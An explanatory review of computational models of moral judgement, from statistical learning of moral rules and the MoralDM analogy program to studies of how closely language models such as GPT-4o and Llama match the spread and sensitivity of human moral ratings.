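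The model is hierarchical, because it learns about groups and individuals together. It assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group. After watching several of Maria's neighbours, the learner can estimate that average and use it to make a reasonable guess about another neighbour after seeing very little of that person's behaviour. This could help explain how children come to share their society's values, such as its view on whether hiring a brother is a duty or a form of corruption.

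Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model only in simulations. The learner watched 20 agents, mostly its relatives and members of its own group, make between 500 and 2,000 decisions. It quickly learned the weights of people close to it but remained very unsure about those of outsiders. A child may well see that many decisions, but this is far more evidence than the four examples in Partington and colleagues' experiments.

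A learner that has inferred other people's weights must still choose its own. In the model, it moves its weights towards those of the people it values, beginning with a parent. It also adjusts its weights when they conflict with its feelings about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who becomes attached to Jim, an escaped slave, and can no longer accept a morality in which Jim hardly counts. Giving more weight to everyone removes the conflict and also benefits people other than Jim.

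The simulations began with agents who cared mostly about their relatives and their own group. Impartial principles became dominant after three generations when 25% of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, but little changed when only 5% did. If agents mostly became attached to people they already met often, the change took about ten generations even at 25%. Without the adjustment for conflicting feelings, almost nothing changed.

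May thinks something like this happened to American attitudes to gay people, which changed across many age groups and religions as people learned that friends and relatives were gay. Learning rules statistically from parents would not explain this change, because many of the people who changed their minds were already adults. But the model does not explain why some people keep their principles and make an exception for one friend, or reject the friend instead. It also has no rules such as "do not do this, whatever the consequences", and it puts all goods on one scale, so it cannot represent a protected value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and suggest combining their model with work on rule learning such as Nichols's.

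### Whether the rules are too simple

Mikhail objects that the rules in Nichols's experiments are far simpler than real moral knowledge, which includes prohibitions of assault and fraud, excuses such as duress and provocation, and duties to rescue people and avoid unreasonable risks. The experiments show that adults can learn who may wear a ribbon, or even that a rule covers only acts, but not that children could learn all this from examples.

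The size principle gives some support to this objection, because a learner who follows it is slow to detect small exceptions. Suppose that one blow in ten is in self-defence, and that a child sees people scolded only for the rest. A rule against hitting except in self-defence covers 90% of blows, so each scolding multiplies its odds relative to a rule against all hitting by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. It would take 22 scoldings to raise those odds tenfold.

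A rule with an exception for hitting people in hats would gain just as much support as one with an exception for self-defence if one blow in ten landed on someone in a hat and the child had seen no scolding for those. The child must therefore find the self-defence exception more plausible to begin with in order to prefer it. A child can learn more from examples if adults explain their judgements. One who hears "he hit you first, so it's all right" has learned about self-defence from one case.

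Duties pose a different kind of problem for Ayars and Nichols's explanation, which requires most of the rules children learn to be act-based. May points out that people often wrong each other by failing to act, as when they leave debts unpaid or forget birthdays. Children can learn duties to act if they hear enough complaints about omissions, but if they hear many, it is less obvious that most of the rules they learn are act-based.

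Mikhail also objects that the statistical theory takes for granted the concepts that learners use, such as agent, intention, cause and wrong. This is true, but most of these concepts are not specifically moral, and children need them to understand almost anything people do. Lopez accepts that some social and normative abilities are probably innate and denies only that children need an innate faculty for morality in particular. This reply is weakest for the concept of wrong, because a learner who had no idea that acts could be forbidden would not know what "don't!" was evidence of.

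Mikhail says that Nichols shows only how children might learn moral rules, which does not answer nativists, who had argued that such learning was improbable rather than impossible. Experiments with invented islands cannot show how probable it is, because the researchers decide what evidence participants get. A better test would use recordings of family life to count how often young children hear someone scolded for causing harm, scolded for allowing it, or excused. Researchers could then give a learning model only those examples and see whether it learns the distinctions that children make at the same age.

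## Judging a new case by analogy: story experiments and the MoralDM program

People can also judge a new case without a rule, by comparing it with a case or story they remember. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, gives an example from Islamic law. The Qur'an forbids wine but does not cover nabidh, an alcoholic drink made from dates. Jurists compared the two drinks and concluded that nabidh is forbidden too, because it intoxicates, which is the reason wine is forbidden. They do not accept analogies based only on physical similarity.

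### How two cases are aligned

Psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, describes how people make such comparisons. In this theory, people represent each case as a set of things with attributes and relations to each other. For example, being red is an attribute of wine, and intoxicating is a relation between wine and its drinkers. People also represent higher-order relations, which connect one relation to another, as when the law forbids people to drink wine because it intoxicates them.

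To compare the cases, a person pairs up their parts. Wine goes with nabidh, and "wine intoxicates drinkers" goes with "nabidh intoxicates drinkers". The ban on wine has no partner in the new case, but it is connected to the fact that wine intoxicates, which does have one, so the person can infer a ban on nabidh. Gentner and her colleagues call this a candidate inference. If the parts can be paired in several ways, people prefer the pairing that keeps the largest system of connected relations. The colour of the drinks hardly matters, because the ban does not depend on it.

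People first have to remember the old case, and at this stage surface details matter more than structure, the way a story's parts are related. In laboratory experiments, a new story mostly reminds people of stories with similar characters and settings, even if those stories make a different point. Once people have recalled a story, structural similarity best predicts whether they will draw a conclusion from it. Experts are better than beginners at recalling cases with a similar structure, and so are people who have compared several stories of the same kind. Someone who has heard a famous story many times, in different versions, might therefore recall it as an expert would.

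### The wrestler and the boy soldier

In 2009 Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, tested whether Iranians use well-known stories in this way. They first asked 199 Iranians to name moral stories, then chose two of the most popular ones that were neither religious nor political. In one, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali visits a mosque on the morning of a match and sees his young opponent's mother praying for her son to win so he can buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali then loses the match on purpose.

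Participants never read this story. They read one of four new versions about a man called Ali, without an ending, and said whether he should win the match or lose it to make the mother happy:

- In the surface change, Ali plays ping-pong, and the opponent needs the money to get married.
- In the structural change, Ali is a wrestler again, but the mother wants the prize to buy herself expensive clothes.
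- The third version combined the ping-pong with the clothes.
- In the last version, Ali is the young challenger, and the mother is praying for the champion to keep his title. Dehghani and colleagues regarded this as a change to the story's protected value, since the strong no longer give something up for the weak.

The second story is about Hossein, a boy pictured on an Iranian banknote, who fought in the Iran–Iraq war and stopped a column of tanks by jumping under one with a grenade. The surface change moved the story to the war in Bosnia and replaced the tanks with buses. In the structural change, the boy could instead run to his commander, who would order other units to attack. In the version that changed the protected value, the boy was a Serb fighting Bosnians, so he was no longer defending Muslim land.

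The participants were 364 Iranians, mostly aged about 18, and 48 students at Northwestern University in the United States, who read translations with more familiar names and sports. The table gives the share who chose the sacrifice:

| Story and group | Surface change | Structural change | Both changes | Changed protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83% | 65% | 82% | 68% |
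| Wrestler, Americans | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soldier, Iranians | 50% | 32% | 45% | 30% |
| Soldier, Americans | 33% | 17% | 25% | 22% |

The structural change lowered the share of Iranians who chose the sacrifice by 18 percentage points in both stories, as the theory predicts. The differences among the Americans were not statistically significant. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that Iranians had applied the old stories to the new cases when the structures matched, and that Americans could not because they did not know the stories.

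### Whether the stories explain the answers

The structural changes also gave even people who didn't know the stories a better reason to refuse the sacrifice. Buying someone expensive clothes is a weaker reason to lose a match on purpose than buying her a house, and a boy who can stop the tanks by fetching his commander has little reason to sacrifice himself. The experiment therefore needed a control group large enough to show how much the changes affect people who have never heard of Pourya Vali or Hossein.

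With only about 12 people for each version, the American group was too small to distinguish a gap of less than about 35 points between two versions from chance. In the soldier story, the structural change lowered the Americans' answers by 16 points, almost as much as it lowered the Iranians'. In the wrestling story, nearly all the Americans thought Ali should win in every version, so their answers had no room to fall. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Americans may treat playing by the rules of the game as a protected value.

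They calculate that even with as many Americans as Iranians, the chance of finding all of the same differences would have been under 2.5% for the wrestler story and under 10% for the soldier story. But those are the chances of finding every difference at once, and a single real difference between the surface and structural versions would be enough to suggest that people were responding to the reasons in the new case and not to an old story.

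The Iranians' answers to the version with both changes are also a problem for the theory. The mother wants clothes in this version too, so the theory predicts fewer sacrifices than after the surface change alone, but the figures were 82% and 83%. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that participants drew on other Iranian stories that praise sacrifice, such as one about a running race. Among participants who chose the sacrifice, 31% mentioned another story after reading this version, compared with 12% after reading the version with only a surface change. This explanation may well be right, but if several stories can each produce the same answer, the experiment cannot show that a particular one did.

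The recall figures in Dehghani's dissertation allow a more direct check. After the surface change, 66% of Iranians said the case reminded them of Pourya Vali (55% chose the sacrifice and 11% did not). Since 83% of the whole group chose the sacrifice, about 28% must have chosen it without mentioning the story. So about 82% of those who did not mention the story chose the sacrifice, compared with 83% of those who did. The two rates are also nearly equal after the structural change (66% and 64%) and after both changes (82% and 82%). People who mentioned the story were clearly more willing to make the sacrifice only in the version with the changed protected value (77%, against 61% of the others).

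Dehghani answers the suggestion that general Iranian values explain the results by looking at what participants wrote about the two stories. Of those who mentioned a structural similarity to the Pourya Vali story, 92% chose the sacrifice, compared with 29% of those who mentioned a structural difference. But participants chose first and compared the stories afterwards, so they may have looked for similarities or differences that justified their choice. People could also have used the story without being aware of it, in which case their reports are not good evidence either way.

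A third story in the dissertation provides better evidence. All Iranian third graders read about a farmer who finds a railway line blocked by a landslide, sets fire to his coat and stands in front of the train to warn the driver. The surface change replaced the train with a bus and the landslide with an earthquake. In the structural change, the farmer could get the station manager to reroute the train, and risking his life would make him famous and might earn him a cash prize.

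Among Iranians, 83% chose the risk after the surface change, 56% after the structural change and 47% after both. The American figures were 46%, 37% and 48%. This time the result for the version with both changes fits the theory, and the Americans' answers did not decline in the same way. There were still only about 16 Americans for each version, so chance could hide a large effect. But it would be surprising if the changes mattered as much to people who had never heard of the farmer.

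The farmer's story was also the only one of the three that people recalled as laboratory experiments predict. Changing its surface details lowered recall from 98% to 88%, whereas Iranians recalled the wrestler's and soldier's stories at least as often after a surface change as after a structural one. Dehghani thinks the stories differ in this way because everyone has read the same version of the farmer's story, while the other two exist in many versions.

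Iranians and Americans differ in far more than the stories they know. A stronger experiment would teach a story to randomly chosen people who had never heard it, then ask them about a similar dilemma some days later. If the story matters, the gap between their judgements of the surface and structural versions should be larger than it is for people who learned an unrelated story.

### How MoralDM reaches a decision

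The story experiments grew out of work on MoralDM, a program that combines written rules with analogies to solved cases. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) explains how the program works, using the dilemma of whether to divert a food convoy.

A researcher first rewrites the dilemma in simplified English. A language program then turns the sentences into logical statements, and the researcher chooses a reading when a sentence is ambiguous. One statement records that there is an act of ordering, another that "you" perform it, and others that it causes 100 people to die. Using a program is faster than writing the logic by hand, and it makes it harder for researchers to describe a case, perhaps unintentionally, in a way that produces the answer they want.

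MoralDM then searches for protected values, using a list that the researchers added to its database of more than a million everyday facts. Each entry in the list pairs a kind of thing with a kind of event, such as "person" with "dying". The convoy dilemma matches this entry.

Next, the program calculates each option's utility, which is the good it does minus the harm. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, which gives 900. Leaving it alone gives −900. The program then checks whether the two utilities are close or differ by an order of magnitude. This step is meant to reproduce the low sensitivity to quantity of people with protected values.

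A set of rules uses the result:

- If the case involves no protected value, choose the option with the highest utility.
- If it involves a protected value and the utilities are close, choose the option that does not violate the value, which usually means doing nothing.
- If it involves a protected value but the utilities differ by an order of magnitude, choose the option with the highest utility.

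At the same time, a separate part of the program looks for analogies by comparing the new case with every solved case in memory, using the Structure-Mapping Engine, which is based on Gentner's theory. A solved case counts only if it is similar enough to the new one and the utilities are either close in both cases or different in both. The program then applies the old decision to the new case. In a solved case about road-safety funds, for example, the decision was to leave the money where it was, so the analogy supports leaving the convoy alone. When solved cases support different options, the program chooses the option with the most supporting cases and breaks ties by average similarity.

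If the rules and the analogies agree, MoralDM gives their shared answer. If only one of them produces an answer, MoralDM uses that one, and if neither does, it gives none. When they disagreed, the 2008 version used the rules' answer. The version Dehghani described a year later used the analogy's answer instead if the stored case was very similar to the new one.

### The arithmetic of the convoy

The test for closeness uses a number *k* between 0 and 1. A higher *k* means that the program pays less attention to quantities. For utilities A and B:

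close: |A − B| ≤ k × the larger of |A| and |B|

different: |A − B| > k × the larger of |A| and |B|

(There is also a third relation, "greater than", which holds when |A| ≤ k × |B|.) The program sets *k* from the utilities, and then raises or lowers it by an amount ε:

k = 1 − |A| ÷ |B|

ε = k ÷ (1 − k) if k is below ½, and (1 − k) ÷ k otherwise

The program uses k + ε if the case involves a protected value and k − ε if it does not. For the convoy, k is 1 − 900 ÷ 900 = 0. Dehghani and colleagues state that ε is 1, so the protected value raises k to 1 and makes the two utilities close. Under its rules, the program therefore leaves the convoy alone, as most participants did.

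These figures do not follow from the formulas. When k is 0, ε is 0 ÷ 1 = 0, not 1, so the protected value changes nothing. Even if k were 1, the utilities would fail the test, because 900 and −900 differ by 1,800, which is more than 1 × 900. By the formulas as printed, the utilities differ by an order of magnitude and the program should divert the convoy, the opposite of its reported answer.

The same mistake appears in the dissertation and in a companion paper, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, where Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues print the same formulas and the same values for the convoy. Another companion paper, *MoralDM*, leaves out the formulas for k and ε and refers readers elsewhere. In it, Dehghani and colleagues call the road-safety case's utilities of 150 and −150 "almost equal". These utilities also fail the test, since their difference is 300 and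 the limit is at most 150. Two utilities of equal size and opposite sign can never be close, because k would have to be at least 2.

The program may have used different numbers. The rules in an appendix to the dissertation calculate k from the deaths an option causes and the lives it saves. For the convoy, k would be 1 − 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9, and ε would be 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. With a protected value, k rises to 1.01 and the limit is 1,011, so the difference of 900 is below the limit and the numbers count as close. Without a protected value, k falls to 0.79 and the limit is 789, so the numbers count as different. The papers report these same two results. But the k of 1.01 is slightly above its supposed maximum of 1, and the rules in the appendix put a minus sign in front of the deaths. Unless the program drops that sign before comparing, the difference is 1,100, which is above both limits,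 and the numbers are not close even with a protected value.

A more serious problem with this version is that, before any adjustment for how the harm comes about, a protected value makes the program ignore numbers completely. For any two positive numbers, the formula sets k so that k times the larger number is exactly the difference between them, and adding any ε then makes them close. If one person would die to save a million, k is 0.999999, and the protected value still makes the two numbers close. Real people with protected values, however, are more willing to do harm when it saves more lives.

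The papers also disagree about those adjustments. Waldmann and Dieterich found that people pay more attention to the number of lives when an act redirects a threat than when it moves a victim. All three papers from 2008 describe the program as doing the reverse, and only the dissertation describes an adjustment that matches the finding. One of the 2008 papers describes the program as more sensitive to quantities when harm is indirect, and the other two describe it as less sensitive. The program may still have produced the reported decisions, but nobody could rebuild it from these descriptions and be sure of getting the same answers.

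### How well the program matched people's answers

Dehghani and colleagues ran three tests of MoralDM. In the first two, they counted the program's decision as correct if it matched what most participants in the original experiment had chosen.

The first test used eight dilemmas, four from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich. MoralDM got all eight right, as did its rules alone. Its analogies alone got five right, partly because the program had no stored case to compare with the first dilemma.

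The second test used all 12 of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, and MoralDM got 11 right. The rules solved eight, and the analogies solved those eight and three more. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for instance, the rules failed because the program had no information that Israelis might regard the land as a protected value. The program found the answer by comparing the dilemma to a similar one about a nature reserve. This test is the best evidence that analogies help the program solve dilemmas that its rules cannot. However, the language program could not translate eight of the 12 dilemmas into logic, so the researchers did it by hand.

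In the third test, they gave the analogy part each of the 254 possible selections of one to seven solved cases from the first test and tested it on the remaining cases. It gave more correct answers as the number of stored cases rose (a correlation of 0.97), mainly because it found an answer more often. Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant. Dehghani compares this to the way people come to rely on recognising situations as they gain experience.

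These scores are less impressive than they look. In every one of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, most people chose to do nothing, so a program that always answered "do nothing" would have scored 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM. The researchers also chose the similarity threshold of 0.45 by trying different values on four of the dilemmas they later used as tests. Only correct decisions went into the program's memory, so it learned from cases that people had already checked for correctness.

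### Culture as a list of values

MoralDM represents a culture partly by its protected values, which the researchers supply. Dehghani's appendix lists ten, pairing, for example, fish with extinction, forests with deforestation, factory workers with layoffs, and the army with operating in a nature reserve. Several closely match particular test dilemmas. To model the Menominee, a Native American people for whom nature is sacred, Dehghani proposes adding the protection of nature to the list. The program can then apply this value to new cases, but it has not learned that the Menominee hold it. It also cannot compare different kinds of goods, such as land and lives.

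Knowing people's values is not enough to predict what they will choose. Dehghani gave 270 Iranians the convoy dilemma and three other dilemmas from Ritov and Baron. About two thirds held human life as a protected value, but 79% of these said they would divert the convoy. Many explained that it is right to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. In the dilemma about fish, 81% of those with a protected value also chose to act. But in the dilemmas about forests and factory jobs, more than 80% of those with a protected value chose to do nothing, as Ritov and Baron would have expected.

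Dehghani concluded that Iranian culture has a distinct kind of moral reasoning, in which people sacrifice something sacred to save more of it. He added a rule for this to the program, which then matched the Iranian majority in all four dilemmas. But he wrote the rule after seeing the answers, so the match does not test it. Under the rule, the program chooses the option with the highest utility. It also maximised utility in the other three dilemmas, because the majority did not hold protected values in those, so a program that only compared utilities would have matched the Iranians just as well.

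The participants' explanation may still matter, because someone who sees diverting the convoy as a sacrifice may feel differently about it from someone who only compares 1,000 with 100, and might refuse other trades that a utilitarian would accept. To show that reasoning about sacrifice is separate from utilitarian reasoning, researchers would need a dilemma in which the two lead to different choices.

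### Simulating the Iranian stories

Dehghani also used MoralDM to simulate the story experiments. He added the three original stories to its memory and gave it the new versions. Applying the rules always led to whatever was best for the main character, such as winning the match. Applying the analogy led to the sacrifice, which the program accepted if the character's intention had the same moral value as in the original. The intention had the same value in the versions with surface changes but not in those with structural changes. When he removed the original stories from memory, the program always chose what was best for the character.

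The simulation depends on the later version's method for settling disagreements, since the 2008 version would have followed the rules and let Ali win every time. It also depends on information that does not come from aligning the stories. The logical version of the Pourya Vali story already contains a statement that his choice has high moral value. Other rules check whether a sacrifice can achieve its aim and whether it would hurt Muslims. This last check applies directly to the version of the soldier story in which a Serbian boy attacks Bosnians.

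Dehghani reports that the program distinguished between the versions and so matched the Iranian results. It gave different answers where the share of Iranians choosing the sacrifice differed. But the earlier tests counted a decision as correct only if it matched the majority, and by that standard the results are mixed. Most Iranians thought Ali should lose the match in all four versions, but the program chose this only after the surface change. After the structural change to the farmer's story, 56% of Iranians would have him risk his life, but the program chose otherwise. Across the 11 versions of the three stories, the program matches the Iranian majority in six and differs from it in four, and Iranians were evenly divided on the other one. Without the stories, it matches the American majority in all 11, because most Americans always rejected the sacrifice.

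A program that gives one answer per case cannot reproduce a change from 83% to 65%. It would need to represent differences between people, for example by giving simulated individuals different stories or different thresholds for accepting an analogy. It could then predict how many people would choose each option.

### Generalising over solved cases

MoralDM compares each new case with every case in its memory. People could not do this with everything they remember, and it would also be hard for a computer with millions of cases. Blass and Forbus (2015) tried to solve this problem in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* with two other programs based on Gentner's theory.

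The first, MAC/FAC, imitates the way people recall cases. It picks out up to three candidates with a quick comparison that mostly reflects surface features, then aligns the structure of each with the new case. The second, SAGE, merges similar cases into a generalisation. It replaces particular things with abstract ones and records how often each fact was true. Suppose it merges three cases in which someone kills one person as a means of saving others, one with a bomb and two with trolleys. The death being a means has a probability of 1, and the bomb has a probability of ⅓. If the program ignores facts with a probability below ½, the bomb no longer affects its comparisons. With enough cases of other kinds, the trolleys' probability would fall below ½ too.

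Blass and Forbus tested the method on four pairs of dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. The two dilemmas in each pair look alike, but most people accept the act in one and reject it in the other. A program that relied on surface likeness would confuse the two dilemmas. In one pair, the act in one dilemma is throwing a bomb onto a patio, and in the other it is throwing a guest onto the bomb. Blass and Forbus left out MoralDM's other dilemmas because the right answer to those was always to do nothing.

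For each dilemma, the researchers gave the program every possible combination of the other seven as solved cases. With generalisations, it did exactly as well as a program that compared the new dilemma with every stored case, and both were perfect when they had all seven. With five or more stored cases, the program did better using generalisations than using individual cases, whose surface details sometimes misled it. It had to search its memory a second time in 35% of trials when it used only individual cases, and in 25% when it used generalisations.

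Both methods were also more accurate than the 2008 version of MoralDM, which according to Blass and Forbus never got more than 75% right using analogies alone. They say the comparison uses the same eight dilemmas, but half of the eight in the 2008 test came from Ritov and Baron, so it may not be fair.

The programs could not give a wrong answer in this experiment, because they rejected any analogy that implied something already recorded as false about the new case. They either found a suitable case or gave no answer. When all seven other dilemmas were in memory, three always had the same moral structure as the new one, so a program that searched them all was very likely to find a suitable case. The experiment therefore shows that generalisations help a program find a suitable precedent quickly, but it provides less evidence about whether the program can recognise one.

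Blass and Forbus write that their program followed the doctrine of double effect without anyone stating it explicitly. But hand-written rules had already classified each harm as a means or a side effect and identified which options involved a protected value. Each solved case also came with the right answer and a logical statement of why it was right, including whether the harm was a means. The program only had to match cases that had the same justification but different details, such as bombs or trolleys, and did not have to discover that the distinction between means and side effects mattered.

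The researchers acknowledge that eight dilemmas about a single principle are a very restricted test, and that people learn from far more stories over a much longer time. They planned to add stories such as Aesop's fables, which would be harder because fables seldom include a logical statement of why their endings are right. A more demanding version of the experiment would give the program the verdicts without the justifications, along with many morally irrelevant facts about each case. The program would then have to learn that people care whether a death is a means to an end, but not whether a bomb or a trolley causes it.

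## How closely language models reproduce human moral judgement

Researchers had to give MoralDM protected values and rules before it could judge the food convoy, and for many dilemmas they also had to write the logic by hand. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in words. It needs no such preparation, so anyone can give it the convoy story in plain English and get a verdict within seconds.

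### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Much of this text contains moral opinions, so the model learns what people tend to write after a description of a lie or a killing. Companies then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give answers that the raters liked.

Some companies also write down the principles they want a model to follow. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than people usually expect of each other. A model's judgements may therefore differ from most people's because its developer intended them to.

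To answer a question, the model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, give the formula:

probability of a word = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all words

T is the "temperature", which researchers can set on many models. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 0, and no other word is likely. The model will say yes 88% of the time when T is 1, 98% when T is 0.5 and 73% when T is 2. Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and treat the answers as if they came from a sample of different people, but how much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature.

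### What counts as matching people

In the trolley study of 42 countries, most people would throw the switch, but only just over half would push the man. A model that always answered yes in both cases would match the majority each time, but not the spread of people's answers, since nearly half reject the push. It would also miss the effect of changing one feature of the case, because its answers would be the same for the switch and the push. Many studies that report good agreement have tested only the average or the majority answer.

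### Delphi and the test of permitted rule-breaking

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models had.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested Delphi and other models on 148 short cases in which someone might be allowed to break a rule. Some cases came from the studies of queues and of Hank and his neighbour's property. The rest concerned an invented summer camp rule that bans "cannonballing" into the pool because the splashes ruin the children's art or the noise distracts them. In one case, a child wants to jump in to escape a bee. The models had to predict whether most people would allow the exception. Most people did so in 39% of the cases.

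The researchers also tried asking InstructGPT, an early model from OpenAI, a chain of questions. They asked what the rule was for, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer became part of the next prompt, and the last question was whether breaking the rule was OK. The table gives the share of correct answers and the F1 score, which is low for a method that never finds the permitted exceptions:

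| Method | Correct | F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 |
| Delphi | 61.3% | 48.5 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 |
| InstructGPT with the chain of questions | 66.1% | 64.5 |

Delphi did barely better than a program that always said no. Asking InstructGPT a chain of questions helped it find more of the exceptions, but mostly in the queue cases, where its F1 score rose from 42 to 62. In the property cases it scored 71, the same as the program that always said no.

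The questions also did not help the model predict how many people would allow an exception. With or without the questions, its estimates were off by an average of 38 percentage points, slightly worse than random guessing, which was off by 35. When the researchers asked InstructGPT to explain its answers, 79% of its explanations quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances of the case.

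### Agreement on the average answer

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 acts correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 of these acts and 374 Americans. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99.

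These figures are less impressive than they look, because the 30 acts were all clearly good or clearly bad. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people gave every act an average rating either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A program that only labelled each act "good" or "bad", and did so correctly, would correlate with the human averages at 0.99. The result shows that the models can distinguish acts like rescuing a kitten from acts like shaking a baby, but it is almost no evidence of how they would judge a case in which a rule and the consequences conflict.

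A model can also match people's judgement of a person's character while describing that person's motives quite differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The study compared two published samples, of 125 and 742 people, with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Correlations between the models' and people's average ratings of the doctor's character ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

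Each of these correlations compares only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do, so it can be high even when the model makes a large error. Llama's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the smaller sample's, although Llama rated a doctor who stayed silent almost the same as one who went to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale).

People in the smaller sample did not think that a doctor who reported the fraud wanted to help others more than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 points), but they did suspect more hostility towards a colleague (0.66 points). All five models rated the reporting doctor as more helpful, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and none raised its rating of hostility as much as people did. In four of the models, ratings of hostility were also less closely related to ratings of character than in people. If these patterns hold in other stories,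 a detail that suggests spite should affect the models' judgements less than people's.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found a similar mismatch in the reasons for a judgement. When judging whether an excuse cancelled a duty, people most often chose the reason that the excuse was irrelevant (38%), while leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). Suppose someone breaks a promise to walk a friend's dog because the friend has bought a new car. The excuse fails because the car has nothing to do with the promise, but one could also simply say that breaking the promise is wrong. Both reasons support the same verdict here, but recognising a good excuse in another case requires considering whether it is relevant to the duty.

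### The spread of answers

Models' answers usually vary much less than people's. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 202 people rated how immoral it was for someone to make a judgement based on statistical likelihoods. Their average rating was 5.57, close to GPT-4o's 5.40, but the standard deviation was 1.50 for people and 0.64 for GPT-4o. A Claude model averaged 7.0, at or very near the top of the scale.

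Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied this difference using choices from earlier experiments, in which participants had decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers gave the same choices to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B, and several versions of Gemini. Hadi Hosseini led the study, and the team presented it at a conference in June 2026 (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State University).

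In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. People went against the majority view 17.3% of the time. The researchers gave each model the whole set 60 times. The models went against their own usual choices less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama (about two answers out of 840) to 6.2% for the least consistent model.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with those of many people. They argue that a single model may advise thousands of people, so what matters is whether its answers reflect the views of the population. That is a good reason to measure the spread of the model's answers, but a narrow spread doesn't show that the model differs from an individual person, who would probably also be consistent if asked 60 times.

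Raising a language model's sampling temperature would make its answers more varied, but not specifically in the cases where people disagree. If the model favours "yes" over "no" equally strongly in an easy case and a controversial one, the proportions of its answers will be the same in both at any given temperature. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduced human judgements only when most people agreed. The match became much worse as disagreement increased.

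Individual people also hesitate more than models do. When participants in the kidney study could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, they did so far more often than even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used the coin most. When the coin was replaced with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", models still rarely chose them.

### Different priorities among patients

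In a second set of choices, 289 people compared eight patients who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or often, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The models mostly agreed with people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, but not always when the younger patient drank more. People generally put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, but people sometimes chose the older one if the younger one drank often and had had cancer.

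Dickerson and colleagues compare DeepSeek's pattern of choices to the order of words in a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. On this reading, no advantage in drinking or health could make up for being older, just as no benefit can outweigh a protected value. But a model that gave 4 points for an advantage in age, 2 for drinking and 1 for health would make the same choices, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test patients whose ages differed by one year instead of 40.

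The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%. A decision tree, a simple statistical method with no knowledge of language, got 78%, so the moral text Qwen had learned from gave it no advantage in this task.

Training also made the models flip the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips were for choices that the person had been willing to make. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped the coin.

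### Changing one feature of a case

Schröder and colleagues also changed a few words in each of their 30 descriptions, so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points on the scale from −4 to 4. GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. These are some of the changes:

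| Original act | Changed to | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

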